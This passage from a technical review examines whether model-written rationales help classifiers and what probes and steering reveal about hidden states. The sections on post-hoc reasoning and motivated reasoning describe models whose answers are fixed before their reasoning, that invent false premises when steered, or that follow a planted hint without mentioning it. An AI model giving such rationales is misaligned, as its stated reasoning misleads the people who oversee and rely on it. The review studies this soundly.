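A classifier can also be trained to write a rationale itself before giving its label. In *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*, Henrichsen and Krebs (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 16,000 short texts, each labelled with one of six emotions. They trained one copy to output only the emotion and another to output a rationale followed by the emotion. A separate model, which was given the correct emotion for each text, wrote the training rationales. At test time, the classifier received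 only the text and wrote its own rationale.

Overall accuracy on 2,000 test texts rose from 49.7% to 58.4%. Most of the improvement came from sadness, where accuracy rose from 44.3% to 63.9%, and fear, where it rose from 32.7% to 50.9%. For surprise, the rarest emotion, accuracy fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The researchers suspect that their rationale-writing model explained surprise poorly and that the classifier had too few examples to learn to compensate.

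### Reasoning without a trained classifier

If reasoning reliably improved a language model's own verdicts, it would be more plausible that rationales help other classifiers. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested whether it does, using nine language models and five datasets, with no training and no downstream classifier. They asked each model for a label directly, had it think step by step first, or used one of five more elaborate methods, and ran each combination five times.

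The table shows macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, for four of the models. Each arrow goes from the score with direct answers to the score with chain of thought.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 80.9 → 81.5 | 78.3 → 83.9 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 87.9 → 86.7 |
| Type of question | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 92.6 → 92.3 |
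| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.2 → 90.9 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 70.2 → 62.0 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 85.9 → 86.0 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 62.1 → 52.2 | 32.0 → 53.0 | 53.7 → 60.6 | 75.0 → 75.3 |

Across all nine models, chain of thought raised the score in 26 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks such as irony, where the intended meaning differs from the literal one. In one of their examples, a model recognised the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as ironic only after reasoning. But with chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B lost eight points on irony and ten on sarcasm, and Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse on both.

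The largest gains came from models that had done very badly without reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for instance, labelled only 32.1% of the sarcasm tweets correctly when it answered directly, and 58.6% with chain of thought. Because there are only two labels, swapping its direct answers would have raised its accuracy to about 68%, higher than with chain of thought. A downstream classifier would learn that kind of correction from the training labels, and might gain nothing from the reasoning.

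Labelled examples can also provide some of the benefit of reasoning. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's score for direct answers on news topics rose from 78.3 to 86.0, above the 83.9 it had reached by reasoning without examples. On irony, its direct-answer score rose from 44.0 to 60.7. Examples may help because the correct label often depends on the annotators' conventions. One model correctly put "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" in the category for questions about people, but after reasoning it switched to "description", which is sensible but doesn't match the dataset's label.

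Extra computation often did little to improve classification. Chain of thought roughly doubled GPT-5.2's token use, from about 82,000 to 170,000 per run, while its macro-F1, averaged over the five datasets, went from 87.3 to 87.1. Sampling several chains and taking a majority vote used more than a million tokens and reached 87.7. A longer single chain used about 299,000 tokens and reached 89.0. For Qwen3-8B, voting raised the average macro-F1 from 65.8 to 78.0, but a method that explores a tree of thoughts used nearly four times as many tokens as voting and reached only 69.4. With the tree method, GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 on news topics fell from 82.8 to 48.0.

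Guo, Zhang and Qin evaluated the models' labels but not their rationales, so a model could have written useful reasoning and then chosen the wrong label, as ChatGPT did in the Jeb Bush example. Their results still cast doubt on the idea that reasoning about a text generally reveals more than reading it directly.

### Knowledge that the text lacks

A rationale is most likely to help when it adds information that the classifier could not get from the text. Gatto and colleagues hoped that ChatGPT's rationales would supply background knowledge, and expected them to help less where the text already contains everything needed, as in some inference tasks.

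Their results for separate topics partly fit this. Adding the rationale to the tweet raised F1 from 59.0 to 78.7 for Hillary Clinton and from 56.6 to 70.6 for feminism, but left it at about 64 for abortion. Knowing who a politician's allies and opponents are may matter more for the Clinton tweets, although differences in wording between the topics could also explain the pattern. For climate change, F1 was 69.3 with the rationale alone and 54.1 with the rationale and the tweet together. Only 26 of the 564 climate tweets are "against", so a few test tweets can change that score a lot.

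The model that writes the rationale may also lack the relevant knowledge. One tweet supported Trump without mentioning him, through a claim about voter fraud that was popular among his supporters, and ChatGPT missed the connection. The researchers point out that a classifier can sometimes learn such connections from similar tweets in the training set, which would explain why using tweets and rationales together worked best on the Biden data.

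Researchers have also used language models to supply supporting text for fake-news detection. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, designed ARG (adaptive rationale guidance), a network that gives rationales to a detector. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, compared their own system with ARG on articles that GPT-4o had rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. The rewriting was meant to change the tone but not the facts, so each article kept its original label.

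Their prompt did not ask GPT-4o whether an article was true. It asked only for "extra information", so the output was closer to background notes than to a chain of thought. One copy of RoBERTa re-encoded these notes, while other copies encoded versions of the article. For each token of the article, an attention step then drew information from the notes, and a gate decided how much of it to use:

R = g ⊙ R′ + (1 − g) ⊙ Z

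Here Z holds the article's hidden states, R′ holds the information from the notes, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The network computes g from both sources, and each entry of g lies between 0 and 1. When g is close to 0, the notes have little effect on the detector.

On the original articles, the notes raised accuracy over that of a similar detector that read only the news, from 88.8% to 90.6% on PolitiFact, from 75.9% to 76.7% on GossipCop and from 92.6% to 94.0% on LUN. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, so its gain averages fewer than two articles per run over ten runs. On the rewritten articles, the notes helped in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and emotion.

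Averaged over the four emotions on LUN, accuracy was 87.1% without notes and 88.5% with the full system. When the researchers removed the gate and a training loss that depended on it, accuracy fell to 84.7%, which means that simply adding the notes was worse than leaving them out. Removing only the loss lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, so removing the gate probably caused most of the drop.

ARG reached 85.4% on the original LUN articles, well below the detector without notes. Guo, He and colleagues had replaced the rationales that ARG was built for with their own notes, so this isn't a fair test of Hu and colleagues' design. A more basic limitation of their main experiment is that GPT-4o wrote the notes from the original article, before the emotional rewriting, while a detector in real use would often have only the rewritten version. Nobody checked the notes as independent evidence,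 so a more accurate detector may still have relied on false statements in them.

### The quality of the generating model

Whether rationales help a classifier can depend on which model wrote them. Gatto and colleagues repeated their experiment with two smaller open models. With Llama 2 7B, adding the rationale to the tweet raised F1 by 3.5 points on Tweet-Stance and 3.1 on the Biden tweets, but lowered it by 0.7 on the Trump tweets. With Falcon-7b, it lowered F1 by 3.7 points on Tweet-Stance and 2.3 on the Trump tweets. A classifier could in principle learn to ignore poor rationales, but a couple of thousand examples were evidently too few.

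The exception was again the Biden data, where adding Falcon's rationales raised F1 from 73.9 to 76.0. Those rationales alone scored only 53.0, yet ChatGPT's much better ones raised the combined score by just one point more than Falcon's did. Either the weak reasoning still contained something useful to the classifier, or part of the gain on this dataset doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning.

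*Think Then Embed* gives a clearer picture of how the reasoner matters. The system re-encodes the reasoning together with the original input, takes the embedding model's hidden state at the last token as the vector, and picks the label whose vector is closest. The researchers varied which model wrote the reasoning, with these results on ten classification datasets (share of first choices that were correct, in %):

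| Model that wrote the reasoning | 2B embedding model | 7B embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier system) | 59.0 | 62.6 |
| Same size as the embedding model, not trained for the task | 62.0 | 65.5 |
| Same size, trained on a 72B model's reasoning | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| The 72B model itself | 72.6 | 77.4 |

Each improvement in the reasoner improved the classification. The later steps are better evidence of this than the step from the first row to the second, which may also include other changes in training because the first row comes from a different system.

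It is less clear that the improvement came from the step-by-step reasoning. The 72B model wrote intermediate thoughts and then a final summary. When the researchers removed the thoughts and kept the summary, classification accuracy fell by only 1.1 points with the smaller embedding model and 1.7 with the larger. Most of the benefit was therefore available from the summary, which may simply be the answer when the question is about a picture.

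*Reasoning Quality Matters* isolates the effect of the text by adding reasoning from three systems to the inputs of six encoders without retraining them. It measures search performance with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Reasoning from the paper's own system, CoFree, raised the score by 1.75 to 2.94 points on every encoder, and did better than repeating the input or adding noise of the same length. Reasoning from a rival system, UME-R1, lowered the score on five encoders and raised it slightly on the sixth, UME-R1's own.

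Even fluent reasoning can therefore mislead an encoder, as in the paper's example of reasoning that confuses coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino because the names share words. A model's size isn't a reliable guide to the quality of its explanations. In the experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, explanations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 helped the encoders most on HealthFC, but GPT-4o mini's helped more on e-SNLI.

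If the generating model's verdicts are already right nearly every time, the downstream classifier has little to correct and can be unnecessary. Adding a rationale helps most when it contains relevant information but the generating model applies the labels differently from the annotators, as ChatGPT did with stance.

### From written reasoning to hidden states

In the experiments so far, either another model read the rationale or the generating model gave its own verdict. There is much less evidence about whether the gains carry over to the basic design, which uses the generating model's hidden states.

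In *Think Then Embed*, the researchers froze the model that wrote the reasoning and trained a small attention layer to combine its final-layer hidden states into a vector. Averaged over 36 datasets, this scored between 47.1 and 49.3, compared with 68.7 when a separate embedding model re-encoded the reasoning. Adding eight trainable layers, copied from the reasoning model, raised the score to 68.8.

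The useful information was thus available from the hidden states, but the small layer could not extract it. The researchers suspect that the final layer was a poor source of hidden states because it serves next-token prediction. The comparison may be unfair to the basic design, because a vector that has to match many different targets must be better organised than one a classifier uses to choose between two or three labels.

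CoFree, the system in *Reasoning Quality Matters*, uses the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token after the model has written its reasoning. The reasoning is short, averaging 39 tokens on one benchmark and 66 on another for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average score of 40.8 on 22 search datasets, compared with 38.0 for the embedding model it was built from. On code searches, however, the score fell from 11.5 to 9.9.

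These gains depended on a lot of training. The 4-billion-parameter model initially generated almost no usable text, because its developers had specialised it for embedding. The researchers trained it to generate text again while penalising large changes in its vectors. Without that penalty, the model scored 37.1 after the first stage of training, lower than the starting model. They also report that CoFree scored 8.2 points higher than a model trained on the same data without reasoning, but that model scored 5.4 points below the starting model, so the difference exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

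A model that has learned to reason well might produce better vectors without writing out its reasoning, which would save most of the computation. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* with four pairs of models. One model in each pair had received extra reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The researchers turned both into embedding models with identical training and compared them on three benchmarks.

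The differences ranged from −0.26 to +0.67 points, with no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. Chan and colleagues found that the extra training largely preserved the overall arrangement of the vectors, and the embedding training then made the two models in each pair even more alike. A model that reasons better may therefore need to write out its reasoning before its vectors improve. The result is less informative about a frozen generating model, because the embedding training may have erased differences a classifier could have used.

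Very few studies come close to letting a language model reason freely, taking the vector of its final token, and training a small classifier on that vector. CoFree takes its vector from the same place, but the researchers retrained the whole model and used it for search. Ankner et al. and Yu et al. also trained the whole model, as a reward model that computes a score after a written critique. Peng et al. left their chat model unchanged, but asked it for brief answers and trained no classifier. The clearest gains in classification were on stance, and they came from a second model that was trained on thousands of labelled examples and took the rationale as text input.

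## What the hidden states hold before and after the reasoning

A good test score in the basic design shows that something in the final-token vector helps predict the label, but not what it is. For the summit post, the vector might reflect the text's topic and style, such as the glaciers and the dry tone. It might contain the generating model's answer, "for", or some sign of how likely that answer is to be right. It might also contain information from the steps the model wrote, such as the inference that someone who complains of too little action wants more. Of these, only the information from the steps could not already be in the hidden states before the model starts writing.

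### What a linear probe can show

Researchers test what hidden states contain with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on those states. A probe can be the same logistic regression as the downstream classifier in the basic design, but researchers use its predictions only to learn about the hidden states.

If a probe can tell sarcastic posts from sincere ones, the hidden states contain something that separates the two groups in the test set, but it may not be sarcasm itself. For example, a probe for grammatical categories may succeed by identifying the word and predicting its usual category (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026). A sarcasm probe could similarly rely on the word "wonderful".

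A probe can also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. Hidden states depend on the input, so a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from that input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier research. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison, such as how well the probe learns random labels on the training examples or how well a classifier trained on the text alone performs.

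Even if the hidden state contains the information, the model may not use it. For example, a model might have a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and answer "yes" whenever h₁ is positive. If h₂ is 1 for posts with an exclamation mark and 0 for the rest, a probe can detect exclamation marks perfectly, but changing h₂ will never change an answer. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) lists this as one of four principles for interpreting such experiments, and cites evidence that probes can be accurate on properties a model doesn't need for its task.

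Failed probes are hard to interpret too, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from hidden states partway through their reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, while probes that used attention to combine many tokens succeeded.

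The usual test of whether a model uses some information is steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αw

Here w is a direction, such as the weight vector of a probe, and α sets the strength. If the output consistently changes as expected, that is evidence that the direction influences it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that successful steering doesn't explain the mechanism, because the added vector can affect several features at once.

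Probes can sometimes predict a model's behaviour even when steering along their directions fails to control it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the reasoning of Gemma 2 9B and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. The best probe was right 75.3% of the time, about eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Steering along a probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than steering along random directions did. Combining eight directions at the highest strength changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

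Jia and Mu also found that labels can inflate a probe's accuracy. The probe scored 99.9% with their first set of labels, which came from simple keyword rules. Those labels partly tracked the kind of error the researchers had inserted. When a language model relabelled the cases, accuracy on the same hidden states fell to 75.0%.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Pre-commitment means that the model's answer is already settled in its hidden states before it writes its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four yes/no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from a few premises (about the order of books on a shelf, for example),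 whether a social action was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

The prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the prompt-end state was the hidden state at the colon. The researchers let each model reason and answer, then sorted 500 training examples per task by the answer it had given. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It takes the difference between the average prompt-end state for "yes" answers and for "no" answers, and scores a new example by the cosine of the angle between its state h and that difference:

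w = μ_yes − μ_no

s = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

They measured the probe by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold for saying "yes" varies. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy also depends on the threshold and on how common each answer is, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean 90% accuracy.

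The table gives the best layer's AUC on 500 test examples. The brackets give the model's own accuracy in %, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social judgements | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (73.1 → 77.2) | 0.688 (62.4 → 62.2) | 0.996 (78.6 → 81.2) | 0.924 (67.2 → 76.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (87.4 → 87.8) | 0.878 (65.4 → 89.6) | 0.996 (89.8 → 88.6) | 0.956 (77.8 → 89.0) |
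| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (77.6 → 67.2) | 0.707 (64.2 → 67.6) | 0.993 (85.8 → 85.4) | 0.808 (66.4 → 74.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (78.8 → 78.8) | 0.690 (72.4 → 83.2) | 0.998 (88.0 → 86.6) | 0.903 (69.8 → 81.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (75.2 → 87.0) | 0.778 (78.4 → 88.6) | 0.998 (87.0 → 86.4) | 0.961 (79.6 → 87.0) |

The probe almost perfectly predicted the answer a model would give after a paragraph of reasoning when the questions were about anachronisms or social judgements. The probe was much less accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the models' accuracy by an average of 9.7 points. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out the deduction answers while writing out their reasoning.

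The pattern is not fully consistent. Reasoning helped nearly as much on sports, by 9.4 points, yet the probes there reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.96. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B had the highest AUC and gained the most from reasoning, while Gemma 2 2B had the lowest and gained nothing. A low AUC can also mean that a model's answers are partly random. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot predict random changes in the answer between runs.

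Cox and colleagues also don't report how well a classifier could predict the models' answers from the words of the question, a comparison needed to interpret the near-perfect scores. Many of the social questions are about short phrases such as "keeping things clean", and ordinary text features might predict the answers to those fairly well.

A model's answer can be readable before it reasons, but Cox and colleagues describe the model as holding that early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still override it. They took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time, so it rarely needed the reasoning to reach the same answer. They then replaced the reasoning with a version that pointed subtly to the wrong answer. This changed between 52% and 78%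 of the answers on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, and between 10% and 38% on social judgements.

### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction w affects the answer, the researchers added αw to the hidden state at every token the model generated, with a strength α of up to 20. They used questions the model had originally answered correctly, and pushed "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes".

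Adding any large vector to the hidden states might garble the model's output and change its answer by accident. The baseline was therefore a random vector of the same length as w and at right angles to it. A model guessing on a yes/no question would change about half its answers, and the share of answers changed by random vectors generally leveled off near 50%. Steering along w changed more answers than the baseline for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which were less affected by random vectors.

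The steered models also wrote reasoning for their new answers. One model had correctly classified a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. After the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and classified the sentence as plausible. In other responses, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then classified the statement that they were the cheapest as implausible.

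GPT-5 mini classified these responses, including a sample of 200 that it classified twice. In the first round, it labelled 47 of the 200 as having a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, 108 as having both faults, and 5 as sound. The second-round labels matched for 81.5% of the sample. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable false premise takes intact reasoning, so steering must have changed the answer rather than merely breaking the model. But more than half the sample had both faults, so steering evidently often broke the model as well.

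A more serious problem with treating this as proof of pre-commitment is that the researchers added the vector at every generated token, including those where the model stated its answer. The vector could have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" at that point, whatever the hidden state at the end of the prompt contained. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop the steering before the answer phrase. The experiment still shows that a direction estimated before any reasoning can influence both the answer and the reasoning that leads up to it.

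In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason depend more on what they have written.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

A downstream classifier could also use the generating model's confidence to judge when that model's verdict is likely to be wrong. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested whether hidden states predict success on three sets of mathematics problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B reason through the problems, labelled each final answer correct or incorrect, and balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained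 on 10,000 examples.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on vectors from BERT, which received the same text but not the generating model's hidden states. The table shows accuracy in percent before the first token of reasoning and after the last.

| Generating model and problems | Hidden states, before | BERT, before | Hidden states, after | BERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
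| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

The hidden states predicted success before the model had written anything, and were always more accurate than BERT, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. BERT came close in several cases, presumably because the wording of a problem indicates how hard it is. With 1,000 test problems, chance alone can move an accuracy by a point or two, and the researchers reported the best layer for each dataset, which slightly favours the hidden states.

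The finished reasoning made the largest difference for Mistral on algebra, where accuracy rose by 15.5 points and BERT's rose by 11.7. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral failed, it often wrote that the question or the answer options must contain a mistake, and a classifier can use such a statement without processing the algebra.

Hidden states may predict whether a model will succeed without containing its answer. On the Olympiad problems, they predicted Llama's success as well before the reasoning as after it. Yet when the researchers interrupted the model 30% of the way through its reasoning and asked for an answer, only 21 of 100 matched the final one. Interrupting is a crude test, since only 57 matched at the 99% mark. Still, the early signal looks more like an estimate of difficulty than a finished solution. A similar signal could help a stance classifier on ambiguous posts,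 whether or not the rationale was good.

### Hints that the rationale leaves out

The final hidden state can also hold information from the prompt that never appears in the rationale. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert had chosen option A. They compared each answer with the same model's answer without the hint. They called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. They kept only the responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint.

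Probes on the last token of the reasoning could recover which option the researchers had hinted at. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, accuracy was above 86% in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. It was lower for Llama 3.1 8B but still well above chance. Accuracy stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint. So the final hidden state can contain information that is missing from the written reasoning and did not determine the answer.

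A probe could read the hint more accurately at some points in the reasoning than at others. In one layer of Qwen, on questions with a supposed expert's suggestion, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Someone who probed only the middle tokens might have concluded that the model had discarded the hint. Information about the hinted option may have returned near the end because the model was about to choose an answer.

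Probes applied before the reasoning distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned cases, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the hinted prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Probes on the last token did better than GPT-5 nano, though the margin was smaller for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes that were more flexible than linear ones and trained them on thousands of labelled cases. GPT-5 nano had only instructions, so the comparison probably understates what a trained model could find in the text.

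It is also unclear what the early probes detected. A case counts as aligned only if the hint matches the option the model prefers anyway. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether the hint agrees with an answer the model has already formed, or whether the hinted option is a poor one. Neither signal requires the hidden state to contain a plan to write a misleading rationale.

### Hidden states compared with word counts

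Even so, hidden states may also contain the steps of the reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided mathematical reasoning into eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion, breaking up the problem and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the passages and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76.2% of a small sample. The researchers then tested whether they could identify the kind of step from the hidden states.

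A passage's words should reveal a lot about which kind of step it is, since arithmetic is full of digits and final answers tend to begin with "therefore". The researchers trained logistic regressions on plain word counts and on TF–IDF, which gives more weight to words found in few passages. They trained another on only the passage's position in the reasoning. The table shows the AUC averaged over the eight kinds of step, using the better of the two word-based classifiers.

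| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states, averaged over the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

For a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states' advantage over words was 0.041. The probe for Qwen3-8B still reached 0.919 on passages with words typical of a different kind of step. The same word had different hidden states depending on the kind of step it appeared in.

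Jeong and colleagues thus have good evidence that hidden states reflect the function of a passage of reasoning, not just its vocabulary. Part of the probes' advantage over word counts could come from context, because a hidden state can draw on everything before the passage. A trained encoder such as RoBERTa would also be a stronger baseline than word counts. The probes identified the type of a step rather than its quality, and the pattern weakened but persisted when the reasoning contained factual errors. If a classifier detected a deduction in the final hidden state, that would not show that the deduction was sound.

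The experiment also took its vectors from within each step, so it does not show how much information about the earlier steps remains at the last token of a rationale.

### Does accuracy from the final state show that reasoning helped?

If a classifier trained on final-token vectors is very accurate, that does not show that the reasoning produced the useful information. According to the findings above, the model's answer is often readable in its hidden states before the reasoning starts, and the final state contains that answer too. The classifier could therefore be just as accurate if the reasoning had contributed nothing.

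The second premise is nearly guaranteed if the vector comes from just before the model states its verdict. At that point the model computes the probabilities of "for" and "against" from the final layer's hidden state h. If each is a single token, with output vectors u_for and u_against, then

log [p(for) / p(against)] = (u_for − u_against) · h

apart from a scaling step that many models apply to h first. This is a linear classifier, so a logistic regression trained on h can learn to reproduce the verdict. Just after the verdict, the state has received the word itself as input. At other positions and in other layers the premise needs testing, although the hints that Mirtaheri and Belkin recovered at the last token show that such information can survive a long stretch of text.

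Cox and colleagues' results support the first premise for anachronisms and social judgements. But their probes predicted the model's own answer, whereas a downstream classifier learns to predict the gold label. The classifier can copy or relabel a readable verdict, but any accuracy beyond what that achieves must come from something else, such as the topic, the confidence or the steps.

The first premise is weaker on logical deduction, because an AUC of 0.69 leaves much of the answer unexplained. If a probe on the final state could predict the answer well, the model would have done something useful in between, but the written reasoning might not be what helped. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed between 0% and 20% of their correct answers on logical deduction. They may have computed the answer at the last few tokens by attending back to the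 question, without needing the steps.

Harder problems give better evidence that answers can form during reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models on difficult mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an answer. Confidence in the eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence, after 13–23% of the reasoning in one model and 43–68% in another. Later sentences hardly changed it, even where the model appeared to be checking its work. They excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so the result does not show how common pre-commitment is. Boppana and colleagues included easier questions. They found that the answer was readable early in the reasoning when a question mostly required recall, but emerged gradually on graduate-level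 science questions.

Stance detection probably lies somewhere between these extremes. As in the social judgements, a model reads a short text and forms an opinion without calculating anything. But reasoning greatly improved ChatGPT's own verdicts on Tweet-Stance, so it must have changed many of the answers. The results from Jia and Mu's inserted errors are mixed. On a sarcasm task, Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer only 16.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% across all the hard tasks. In most of the sarcasm cases, however, their automatic judge recorded that the model had corrected the error, which suggests that it was at least responding to the text.

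There is also a limit on what reasoning could add to a hidden state. Once the prompt is fixed, the gold label y has no further influence on what the model computes. It follows that

I(y; h_ℓ(N + G)) ≤ I(y; I, x)

where I(a; b), as distinct from the instruction I, is the mutual information between a and b, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The final state can't contain more information about the label than the prompt did. Background knowledge doesn't break this rule, because it sits in the model's weights, which are the same for every post. What reasoning can do is make information that was hard to extract from the text easy for a linear classifier to use.

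The relevant measurement is therefore the difference between two classifiers, one trained on prompt-end states and one on final-token states, with the same posts, labels and settings:

Δ = score(h_ℓ(N + G)) − score(h_ℓ(N))

Afzal and colleagues' table lists six such differences for predicting success, ranging from −0.5 to 15.5 points. If Δ is close to zero for stance, a programmer could skip the rationales and save nearly all the computation. If Δ is large, the gain could still come from the extra tokens or a stated verdict rather than the argument. Separating these explanations requires changing the words of the rationale.

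## What the written words add

The limit on what a final hidden state can contain has a counterpart for the rationale itself. The generating model writes the rationale r from the text x without seeing the gold label y, so p(r | x, y) = p(r | x). (The instruction is the same for every post, so these formulas leave it out.) Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x) = p(y | x)

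Someone who knew exactly how labels depend on texts would therefore make the same prediction with the rationale as without it. In terms of mutual information, I(y; r | x) = 0. A longer rationale doesn't change this, and neither does sampling several.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) derives the same result for software that diagnoses students' mistakes. Suppose a student writes that (−2)² = −4. The student may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign, or may have multiplied −2 by the exponent. A language model can write a convincing explanation of either mistake, but if it has only the answer to go on, its explanation can't show which one the student made. Asking the student for (−3)² could show this, since keeping the minus sign gives −9 and multiplying gives −6. Similarly, if a campaigner and a sceptic could both have written the three sentences in the summit post, more reasoning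 about them won't settle which one did, but another post by the same author might.

The result holds only if the model has no other source of information about the label. It fails if the model can search for the author's other posts, or if the prompt includes the label. It can also fail if the model memorised the test set during training, which is a real possibility for stance datasets that have been public since 2016.

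### Usable information

The ideal predictor in this argument has all the relevant background knowledge and unlimited computing power. A logistic regression has neither, so a rationale can still help it. *Why think step by step?* makes a similar point about people, who can work through steps to reach conclusions they couldn't reach directly, even though they get no new data from the world.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to measure this kind of help. They start from a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on word counts. The V-entropy of y given x is the lowest average penalty that any predictor f in the family can achieve:

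H_V(y | x) = min E[−log f(y | x)], over all f in V

The usable information, or V-information, is how much the input lowers that penalty compared with having no input:

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

If V, the family of functions allowed to make the prediction, contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original but is almost useless to a program that can only analyse plain English. Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information, but it lets the program use the contents.

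A rationale can also make information usable to a classifier, as an invented example shows. Suppose the task is to decide whether a post's author approves of a summit, and the classifier has two features: whether the words are positive and whether the tone is sarcastic. The author approves if the words are positive and sincere or negative and sarcastic, and all four combinations are equally common. The two features together determine the label, but a logistic regression on them can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 for every post, because any weight on positive words helps with sincere posts and does equal harm with sarcastic ones. The features therefore give it 0 bits of usable information. If the rationale combines the two features and states "the author approves" or "the author disapproves", a logistic regression that counts those phrases gets the full 1 bit.

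The programmer could get the same gain without a rationale by adding a third feature, the product of the other two. How much a rationale adds therefore depends on which classifier receives it and what else that classifier receives. The relevant quantity is the conditional version,

I_V(r → y | x) = H_V(y | x) − H_V(y | x, r)

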